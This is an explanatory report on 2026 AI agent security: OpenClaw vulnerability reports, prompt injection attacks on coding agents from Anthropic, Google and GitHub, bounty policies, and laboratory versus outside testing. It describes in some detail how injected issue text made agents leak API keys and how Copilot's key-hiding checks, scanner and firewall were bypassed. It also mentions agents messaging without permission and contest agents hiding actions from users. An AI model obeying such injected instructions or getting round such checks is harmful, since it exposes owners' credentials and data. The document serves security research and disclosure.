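The vincentkoc account probably belongs to Vincent Koc, whom GitHub describes as chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation, which was set up to run the project. If so, the second most frequent finder in early 2026 was an insider, or soon became one. The other 51 credits, about two-thirds of the total, went to accounts that AISLE does not link to any employer. These accounts may belong to hobbyists, students or professionals using nicknames, so the credits don't show how much of the work hobbyists did.

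The people credited with the early discoveries that made the news were professionals. O'Reilly worked for a security firm, and the people behind CVE-2026-25253, the Moltbook find and the largest skill audits all worked for companies that sell security products or services. Academics came later and mostly analysed what others had found.

### What users reported on Reddit and GitHub

Akhond and colleagues, at York University in Toronto, studied the experiences of ordinary users. They collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out posts that might concern security, and the researchers kept the 1,218 that both had selected. People then read all of these and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. The researchers had designed the model screening to let through many irrelevant posts rather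 than miss relevant ones. A check of 200 posts that both models had rejected found none that belonged in the study.

The researchers also took 358 issues marked as security-related from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180 after checking them by hand. They matched every report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of types of software flaw, and assigned 521 labels. Access control accounted for 35.3% of the labels, exposure of private data for 18.4%, and injection for 16.7%. The injection group includes ordinary input-checking mistakes as well as prompt injection, so its share is not comparable with the 2.3% in the Texas A&M study.

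Reddit users mostly described what happened when they ran the agent. One wrote that OpenClaw had begun sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another's agent got stuck overnight repeating a failed task and used about two million tokens in six hours. Others complained that OpenClaw kept passwords in plain text files, or that it had no log they could use to work out what had gone wrong. Some of these problems occurred without anyone attacking the user, and a researcher who only read the code might not have predicted them.

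GitHub issues were narrower and more technical than Reddit posts. They often identified the faulty part of the program, and some led directly to a fix. For example, after someone filed an issue saying that users could not easily see what they were approving, the maintainers added a screen that shows pending actions and waits for approval. Reddit users worried about injection through malicious emails and web pages, while GitHub issues about injection more often dealt with code that failed to check its input.

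Reddit posts received about two labels on average, and GitHub issues just over one. This fits how people write on the two sites, since a Reddit user may list everything that seems wrong with a setup, while a GitHub issue usually covers one fault.

Akhond and colleagues labeled reports by the kinds of weakness they contained evidence of, but did not test whether anyone could exploit those weaknesses. Some of the Reddit posts are not independent discoveries. One warns of more than 900 exposed gateways, a figure that had circulated in news about O'Reilly's search, so its writer was probably repeating a professional's finding. The study is therefore more reliable as a record of users' concerns than as a count of the flaws they found.

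Reddit users also gave each other a lot of advice. The researchers extracted 543 suggestions from 315 comments and grouped them into seven strategies:

| Strategy | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% |
| Isolate it from the rest of the computer | 17% |
| Monitor and record what it does | 14% |
| Be careful with skills and plugins | 12% |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
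| Require a person's approval | 10% |
| Restrict network access | 10% |

Much of this was sound advice that security professionals would also give. One user recommended giving the agent a separate GitHub token that could only propose code changes, so that a hijacked agent could not alter the project by itself. Another advised people to write their own skills and trust nothing on ClawHub. The study did not measure whether the suggestions worked or how many users followed them. Akhond and colleagues concluded that users were often making up for the lack of protections that OpenClaw should have included.

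### How the maintainers responded

Those who reported problems to the project had very different experiences. O'Reilly, who submitted some fixes himself, told 404 Media that Steinberger had "no ego about it" and started on fixes immediately. Ethiack and depthfirst also got quick responses. But OpenSourceMalware tried to reach Steinberger and ClawHub's administrators several times by email and on two social networks before Steinberger answered one of its posts. When he replied, most of the malicious skills OpenSourceMalware had found were still in the project's public copy of the registry on GitHub, even though ClawHub had deleted some of the accounts behind them.

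The difference may come from the type of report. A flaw in the code needs one correction, which the finder can supply, as Ethiack did, but malicious skills keep arriving and somebody has to review them. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the registry review skills before publication, that OpenClaw check digital signatures to detect altered skills, and that the model receive a label distinguishing a skill's text from the owner's instructions.

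The maintainers were also receiving far more reports than they published. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger said the project had received 1,142 advisories, or about 16.6 a day. He had published roughly 469 and closed 60%. The 470 advisories in the Texas A&M study are therefore probably only the published ones, and may not be typical of all the reports. A later post from OpenClaw put the total at 1,309 by 30 April. Steinberger attributed the volume to the project's fame, which he said makes every CVE a "career trophy" for its finder. Large numbers of reports, some of them worthless, were also a problem for other open-source projects in 2026.

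Reporters had marked 99 of the 1,142 advisories as critical, but the talk distinguished between a flaw's severity rating and how exposed users are in practice. A flaw can score high and still affect few people if, for example, it requires an unusual setup.

In February OpenAI hired Steinberger, and the project announced a foundation to take over its management. According to OpenClaw, a group of maintainers, most of whom have other jobs, sorts reports, reviews fixes and publishes new versions. GitHub interviewed seven maintainers, two of whom worked for the foundation and one of whom was a principal software engineer at Red Hat. Before maintainers accept a change to the code, automated tools check it for security mistakes. Another tool, ClawSweeper, helps sort incoming issues and proposed changes.

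OpenClaw now also encourages users to keep passwords and keys out of prompts and logs by storing references to them instead. Better logging makes it easier to reconstruct what an agent did. Users can also run OpenAI's Codex inside OpenClaw with Guardian, a feature that checks each action, so they don't have to choose between approving every action by hand and letting the agent act without approval.

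OpenClaw's post argues that the project became safer quickly because it was open source. The record partly supports this, since outsiders could read the code and some supplied fixes with their reports. But nobody has published a test comparing how often attacks succeed against early and later versions, and a large number of fixes could mean either that the code is now much safer or that it began with many flaws. Openness also did little to stop malicious skills, which attackers could publish as freely as anyone else.

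Many users may not have heard about the flaws. A maintainer can publish an advisory on GitHub without asking anyone, while a CVE requires more paperwork and often a wait. Socket, which sells software security tools, notes that many projects now publish on GitHub first and request a CVE later or never. Li and colleagues found that by April public trackers listed more than 100 OpenClaw advisories but only a little more than ten CVEs. Most of the scanners that companies use to find vulnerable software rely on CVEs, so a company could run a version of OpenClaw with publicly known flaws and get no warning.

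## Spring and summer 2026: flaws that companies paid for but did not announce

Customers of the largest AI companies could also go unwarned. On 15 April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that had worked on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. All three companies had paid a bounty for the finding, but none had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE.

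Guan first found the flaw in Anthropic's tool, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test other agents. He named the attack "Comment and Control" after "command and control", the security term for the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked computers. The attacker sends instructions and receives stolen keys through GitHub, so no separate server is needed.

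### Agents that start by themselves

The affected tools ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a code project. The trigger can be a stranger filing an issue or opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Posting text can therefore be enough to start an agent, whereas an attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to wait for somebody to ask an agent about the page. The project's owner also gives these programs the "secrets" they need, such as API keys and access tokens.

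Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, it caught a flaw in the company's own code that would have let an attacker run commands. But *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) shows that the tool copied each pull request's title directly into the model's prompt and did not restrict which commands the model could run. Guan put instructions in a title that got Claude to collect an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token and report them as a security finding, which the tool then posted as a comment on the pull request. Both credentials also appeared in the job's log, which project owners seldom read.

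Google's Gemini CLI Action helps handle GitHub issues. The researchers wrote an issue and several comments, one of which contained a section made to look like trusted content. Gemini then posted its own API key in a public comment.

GitHub had protected its Copilot agent better, with three software checks that did not depend on the model. One kept keys away from the commands Copilot ran, another scanned code for keys before Copilot uploaded it, and a firewall limited which sites Copilot could contact. Guan got past all three. The first check covered only some of the running programs, and Copilot could still read the keys held by the others. The scanner searched for the usual format of GitHub's keys, so it missed keys that were encoded differently. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub because the agent's job is to upload code there. Lists of approved sites had failed in a similar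 way at Google, Writer and OpenAI.

The Copilot attack worked only if a developer assigned the attacker's issue to Copilot. The attacker put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the developer saw only an ordinary request. Copilot then put four credentials into a pull request, where the attacker could download them.

Guan called this the first public demonstration of a single prompt injection pattern across three major agents from different companies. That claim seems overstated, since Rehberger's series had shown much the same weakness in many coding agents the previous August. The new element was that two of the attacks needed no action from the victim once the agent was set up. Guan did not name any victims or give success rates in the post.

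### Three reports and what they paid

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* gives the dates for Anthropic. The dates for Google and for the report to GitHub are less certain. They come from *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a post on the blog VibecodedThis.

| Company | Date | Bounty | What the company changed |
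|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported October 2025, paid November | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Google | Resolved between October and November 2025 | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub | Reported February 2026, paid March | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens. When he confirmed that it could, the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical).

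GitHub first closed the report, telling Guan that the issue was known and posed no significant risk, and that its staff could not reproduce the attack. Guan then reverse-engineered Copilot and sent GitHub the code meant to keep keys away from commands, which showed that GitHub had intended to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but still called the flaw an "architectural limitation".

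The payments were small for such serious flaws. The team that found 39 unknown flaws in Windows earned about $5,200 per flaw on average. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that Anthropic's bounty programme handles flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in a model's safety. Anthropic's low payment may also reflect how few customers it thought were at risk, which a severity score does not measure.

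None of these changes removed the weakness. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Gemini still had the same tools after Google's fix, so a successful hijack could do as much harm as before. Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used, but he pointed out that other commands do the same thing. He had not tried to fully bypass the new version, so he was inferring from the design that the attack still works in principle.

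Guan would rather give each agent only the commands and keys its task requires. An agent that reviews code, for example, may not need to run commands at all. This matters more in GitHub Actions than on a programmer's own computer. Anthropic had fixed Claude Code's 2025 leak by making it ask permission before running certain commands, but nobody is watching an automatic job to answer.

### Who stays exposed when a fix is silent

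Some of Anthropic's users got the fix automatically, because the example settings in the documentation for *claude-code-security-review* fetch the newest version every time the tool runs. Other users "pin" a version, which means they keep using it until they choose to change it. Pinning is a sensible precaution against malicious updates like the one to postmark-mcp, but users who pin rely on security notices to know when to upgrade. Without a CVE, most companies' scanners could not alert them either. As Guan put it, "those users may never know they are vulnerable".

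Upgrading does not help a project whose keys have already leaked. The owner has to cancel the old keys, issue new ones, and search past comments and logs for signs of theft. Few people would do that without a reason to suspect an attack.

Other users may be running the newest version with risky settings. They need to know that letting strangers' text start the agent is still dangerous after the fix. A change in the documentation reaches people setting up the tool, but those who set it up a year ago have little reason to read the page again.

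### The companies' defence

Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The documentation now has a similar warning under "Security Considerations". The warning was public before Guan published but may not have been there when he reported the flaw, since he and The Next Web say that Anthropic updated the documentation afterwards.

Anthropic already knew about the weakness when it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a document describing the new model's abilities and risks. According to VentureBeat, the card describes the review tool as not hardened. That disclosure is useful to customers, but it did not predict the attack, although VentureBeat's headline says it did. Anthropic released the card for the previous model, Opus 4.6, in February 2026, so the 4.7 card came out at least three months after Guan's report.

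Anthropic's better defence is that it designed the tool for pull requests from trusted people, and that users who let it read strangers' work accept an extra risk and are responsible for limiting its permissions. GitHub's default settings support this. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project, and by default GitHub does not give secrets to a program that a fork's pull request starts. Anthropic's example uses a trigger that follows this default, so someone who copied it would have had some protection from strangers. An owner who wanted Claude to review outsiders' code would have had to choose a trigger that does give the program secrets. Guan acknowledges the default and says that some projects use riskier settings, but does not say how many.

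This makes the flaw less widespread than the 9.4 rating suggests. But people who changed the default still needed an advisory, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't publish one. Those people probably include open-source maintainers, who receive much of their code from strangers and have good reason to want it checked.

The same defence works less well for Google and GitHub. Gemini CLI Action reads issues and comments, which anyone can write on many public projects. GitHub's own website hid the text that deceived Copilot's user. GitHub said in its defence that it already knew about the limitation, but most of its customers did not. Google appears to have given no public reason for its silence and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

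One argument against using CVEs for prompt injection at all is that a CVE record normally lists the affected versions and identifies a safe one, but no version of these agents is immune to hostile text. A notice to upgrade could therefore give users false confidence. The Next Web describes such flaws as a grey zone because they arise from how a model behaves and the available remedies are only partial. Even when the maker has no complete fix, however, an advisory can identify dangerous settings and the keys that users need to replace.

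### A second dispute over Claude Code

Guan and Anthropic disagreed again in May 2026 over Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to block connections to any site the user has not approved. Guan had found that the sandbox's filter could accept a malformed address as an approved site, while the operating system connected to a different one. A hijacked agent could have used this to send out private data.

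Guan reported the flaw through HackerOne on 3 April, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. The company told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found the flaw first (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*). Anthropic had published the corrected code on 27 March and released it in Claude Code on 31 March. If its team did find the flaw first, Anthropic had no duty to credit Guan with the discovery.

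His complaint about users is still valid. The flaw had been in the product since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, and Anthropic neither assigned a CVE nor mentioned the fix in its release notes. The fix was in public code, but only someone reading individual changes to a software library would have noticed it. Attackers read such changes, so they can learn about a flaw from an unannounced fix before ordinary users hear of it.

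A CVE might not have reached those users either. Another researcher had found that the sandbox allowed all outside traffic when a user set it to block all of it. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025, and it was recorded as CVE-2025-66479. But the record named the library inside Claude Code, not Claude Code itself. Guan argued that most users had never heard of the library and so had no way to learn that their protection had been off for five weeks.

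### Similar flaws that did get CVEs

Nine days after Guan published Comment and Control, Google issued an advisory about a different flaw in the same Gemini tool. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score, 10.0. Gemini trusted project folders too readily and did not properly enforce its list of permitted tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) reports that a malicious settings file could run commands on the computer before Gemini's isolation took effect.

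Google's advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*, gave users guidance that the Comment and Control fixes lacked. It says that the tool normally updates itself, and that people who have pinned a version should upgrade and check their settings. Google thanked Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security for finding the flaw. The CVE record came two months after the advisory, on 24 June, so anyone who relied on CVEs alone did not learn of this maximum-severity flaw until then.

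Novee also reported a flaw in Claude Code. The agent fetched pages from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking first, because Anthropic had approved the whole site. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that an attacker who hijacked the agent could steal data by making it fetch particular files and reading the data from changes in Hugging Face's download counts. The flaw was in every version from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* reports that Anthropic patched it promptly and published an advisory on 13 June. The CVE record followed on 23 June.

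Researchers presented these findings at the Black Hat security conference in August, along with a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent. A single malicious GitHub issue could start the attacks, as in Comment and Control. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that all three companies had released protections but that organisations with similar default settings might still be at risk.

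Severity does not explain which flaws the companies announced. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the Hugging Face flaw 6.0, or medium, while Anthropic had rated the flaw it left out of the public record 9.4. The scores are also rough. For the Gemini flaw, INCIBE lists 10.0 under the newest version of the scoring system and 7.8 under the older version, but OSV lists 10.0 under the older version.

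The two announced flaws looked more like conventional software mistakes. In each, a rule in ordinary code let through something it should have stopped, and the maker could name the version that fixed it. In Comment and Control, the companies could blame the model for following the wrong instructions. But Anthropic's tool also had an ordinary design fault, which was that it let a program that reads strangers' text run commands without limits. Anthropic changed the code in response and could have described that change in an advisory.

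Two of the flaws Rehberger published in August 2025, in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, had CVEs, so VentureBeat's article is wrong to claim that nobody had yet issued one for prompt injection in a coding agent. The companies already had a way to announce such flaws and used it in some cases.

### What the bounty programmes accept

Anthropic paid for Comment and Control through its existing programme on HackerOne, Google through its Vulnerability Reward Program, and GitHub through its programme for Copilot. Demonstrated theft of credentials was enough for all three to pay, but they judged the flaw very differently. Anthropic called it critical, while GitHub described its $500 as thanks for a thoughtful report.

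OpenAI set out its terms for this kind of flaw in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 25 March. The programme accepts reports of misuse and safety problems that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. In 2024, OpenAI had closed Rehberger's first report about false memories in ChatGPT as a "Model Safety Issue". Someone who finds a similar flaw can now report it to the new programme, and OpenAI's teams can pass reports between the safety and security programmes.

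The new programme covers prompt injection by a third party when it makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It also covers agents taking forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, and other agent actions if the finder can show that the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI also accepts reports of leaks of its proprietary information and ways to bypass its account controls. Anyone testing MCP connections must follow the terms of the other companies involved.

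Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological weapons. It will not pay for getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. The announcement gives no reward amounts and does not cover when finders may publish. Users learned of the Comment and Control flaws only because Guan published them himself, so the lack of publication rules matters.

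### The 50% threshold

OpenAI accepts a report of third-party prompt injection only if the finder can reproduce the behaviour at least 50% of the time. The company does not explain the figure, but a threshold helps because a reviewer who cannot repeat an attack has trouble telling a real flaw from an accident or an invention. GitHub's first response to Guan shows how a report can fail when a reviewer tries to reproduce the attack.

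The difficulty is that a few trials give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. Suppose a finder tries a hijack ten times and succeeds seven times. The observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ± *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

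For seven successes in ten, this gives 0.644 ± 0.248, or about 40% to 89%. The finder has met the threshold in the test but has not shown that the true rate is above 50%. Sixteen successes in twenty give 0.752 ± 0.168, or about 58% to 92%, which is entirely above the threshold. Both the larger number of trials and the higher success rate raise the lower end of the range. Fourteen successes in twenty, the same 70% rate, would give about 48% to 85%, which still includes 50%.

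OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many trials a finder should run or whether the observed rate is enough. In ten trials, a hijack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least half, and one that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of falling short of half. A finder and a reviewer could therefore each run ten trials and reach opposite conclusions. The rate may also change between the two tests if OpenAI updates the model or its defences. Finders can reduce the uncertainty by running more trials and reporting every attempt.

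A flaw below the threshold can still be dangerous, because an attacker needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

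An attack that works one time in ten is far below OpenAI's threshold, yet seven attempts give the attacker a better than even chance.

In practice, attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached that level after eight. Some of the test situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeating the attempt helped less. Safeguards reduced the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment none of the 200 attempts worked.

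The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the product. Someone attacking an agent in GitHub Actions might be able to open one issue after another, although many strange issues could alert the project's owner. An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If 1,000 of them use a vulnerable assistant and the attack works 5% of the time, about 50 people lose data, and each has seen only one suspicious message. The attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI described in its guidance worked in half of the tests, so it would have only just qualified for the new programme.

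A strict threshold also gives finders a reason to delay a report while they make the attack more reliable. This delays the fix and leaves the finder with a more dangerous attack than OpenAI's engineers may need to understand the flaw. A reviewer could instead ask for enough recorded trials to show the behaviour was not an accident, then judge the flaw's seriousness by what the agent can reach and how often an attacker can try.

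## Laboratory testing and outside discovery compared

To meet OpenAI's 50% threshold, an outside finder has to measure how often an attack works. AI companies measure the same thing before they release a model, usually over many more attempts, and publish some of the results in the model's system card. The success rates they report fell sharply in 2026, but outside finders kept hijacking the same companies' products, partly because the companies mostly test models while outsiders attack finished products.

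### How laboratories test for prompt injection

In the simplest laboratory test, testers run a fixed set of previously successful attacks against a new model and count how many work. These sets go out of date quickly because companies train their models to resist known attacks. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models resisted nearly everything in them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For the same reason, Anthropic dropped a benchmark that came out of a 2025 public contest, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reported.

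An adaptive attacker, often another AI model, revises its approach after each failure. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, makes one called Shade. According to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's tests, Shade gets up to 200 attempts to refine an attack. OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test models. A model may do better against an attacker it trained with than against an unfamiliar one. In some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for its prompt injection tests.

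Companies also pay people for red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who do adversarial testing, as well as outside specialists.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection, built from attacks that people submitted to public contests. The table gives the average chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts. The Claude figures come from The Decoder and TechFeed, and the GPT figures from OpenAI.

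| Model | Attacks in the set | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,130 | | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | | 8.5% |

The table shows a fall of about two-thirds both from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Sol to Astra. Because the two companies used different sets of attacks, it can't be used to conclude that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra.

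In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. The previous generation, GPT-5.6, was also more vulnerable to attacks that arrived through tools and outside content than to direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). At Astra's 0.21% failure rate for indirect attacks, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 8.5% of the time, which suggests that they were more effective against Astra than GPT-Red's were.

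Anthropic also reports results for particular uses. In coding, Shade succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. Digital Applied (2026) gives 0.41% for Fable 5, from a test with 200 attempts per scenario.

The biggest change was in web browsing. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded in 80.41% of browser tests without safeguards and 7.43% with them. By July, none had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. The true rate could still be above zero. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

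In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also warned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

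Google has published less. VentureBeat reported that the card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, so anyone comparing the model with its competitors had to use other people's tests.

### From one attempt to many

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.41% per attempt would give about a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰).

The independence assumption failed for Opus 4.6, and an older set of results helps explain why. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks in late 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. The next table compares these rates with two calculations. One assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario. The other assumes that attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and work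 7.5% of the time in the rest.

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance everywhere | 37% of scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column fits almost exactly. Other explanations might fit too, but some scenarios were probably very hard to attack and others fairly easy. An attacker who keeps failing against one agent may therefore do better to try a different one. An average rate is a poor guide to a user's own risk, which depends on whether their setup is easy to attack.

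### Public contests

Public contests combine features of laboratory testing and outside discovery. Anyone can enter, but the organisers choose the models and scenarios and record every attempt, including the failures.

Gray Swan ran a very large competition in attacking AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and rules, and participants tried to make it break a rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and some of the models were not yet public. An automated judge assessed each attack, and experts from the British and American government institutes reviewed appeals.

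A smaller contest followed, covering only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

| | 2025 contest | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
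| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The successor used newer models and set a harder task, since in most scenarios the agent also had to hide its actions from the user in its final answer. The similar percentages therefore do not mean that models had stopped improving.

In 2025 every model failed repeatedly in every kind of task, although Claude models were the most resistant. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct injection in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injection succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct injection in 4.2%. These rates are higher than the 3.4% in the table because a session can include many attempts. The organisers then reran 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and more capable models were not reliably safer. For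 most models, ten attempts raised the figure to nearly 100%.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In the follow-up contest, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used simulated tools were hijacked in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. Even Opus 4.5 was hijacked at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

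Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks on one model worked on others. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models in the contest. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A flaw found in the most resistant model is therefore a warning to other companies too. In the same experiment, 16% of 2,679 saved attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

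Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over everyone's attempts, and a few participants were much better than the rest. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and in four of those groups a single participant had written every attack.

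The organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. The only attacks they published were 95 against Qwen that had failed on every closed model. They planned to hold more contests, and the set of attacks OpenAI used for Astra includes some from one held in April 2026.

### What outsiders found in July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. The attacks included taking control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and planting false information in an agent's memory (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

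The security company Manifold Security found the flaw in Claude for Chrome. The assistant is a browser extension that ran any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click, but it did not check whether the click came from the user. Any other extension on the same browser could fake a click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the user would see no sign of the attack. An attacker first had to get an extension onto the victim's browser.

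This flaw was an ordinary missing check in the code around the model, although according to the headline of Constantin's article, all four cases involved the same flaw. Claude received what looked like a genuine request from its user, so the attacker didn't need to hide instructions in a web page. Testing how well the model resists hostile pages would not have revealed the missing check.

Anthropic released Opus 5 four days after the article appeared. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet". His claim is consistent with Manifold's finding, since a better model does not fix flaws in the extension it runs in.

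Another case that month did depend on the model. On 8 July an independent blogger, veganmosfet (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, reported ten trials of an attack on Anthropic's coding agent. The user only asked for a summary of a project, but the agent could end up running a stranger's code without the user's approval. The agent detected something suspicious and refused in two trials, and Anthropic's safety classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous activity, reacted in four. Neither happened in at least four trials. The blogger thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which had run the code more reliably.

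This looks very different from the 0.41% that Anthropic measured for the same model in coding. But the laboratory rate covers all of an automated attacker's attempts, including poor ones, across many scenarios, while veganmosfet developed one attack against one product and then counted how often it worked. Ten trials are too few for a precise rate but enough to show that the attack was practical. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents, similarly argues of its own cases that a single concrete example can be enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

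### How the two approaches differ

The table gives a case for each of the main differences.

| | Laboratories | Outside finders |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | Mostly the model. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production. | Usually the finished product. Manifold attacked Claude for Chrome as users install it. |
| Access | Unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI had Gray Swan test a version of Astra for the card it published at launch. | What a customer can see. Guan had to reverse-engineer Copilot to show GitHub what had gone wrong. |
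| Time | Large automated runs around a release. Anthropic's test of Fable 5 made 200 attempts per scenario. | Any time after release, often in spare hours. Rehberger worked evenings and weekends for months. |
| Incentives | Safer products and good published results. OpenAI used its card to present Astra as its most robust model. | Curiosity, reputation, sales or bounties. Guan received $100 from Anthropic. |
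| Repeatability | The same attacks on several models. Anthropic ran one set of 1,130 on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. | Often one attack and a few trials. veganmosfet reported ten. |
| Publication | Success rates, with few individual flaws. The cards for Opus 5 and Astra follow this pattern. | Individual flaws, often with dates and the maker's reply. Rehberger published 29 posts in a month. |

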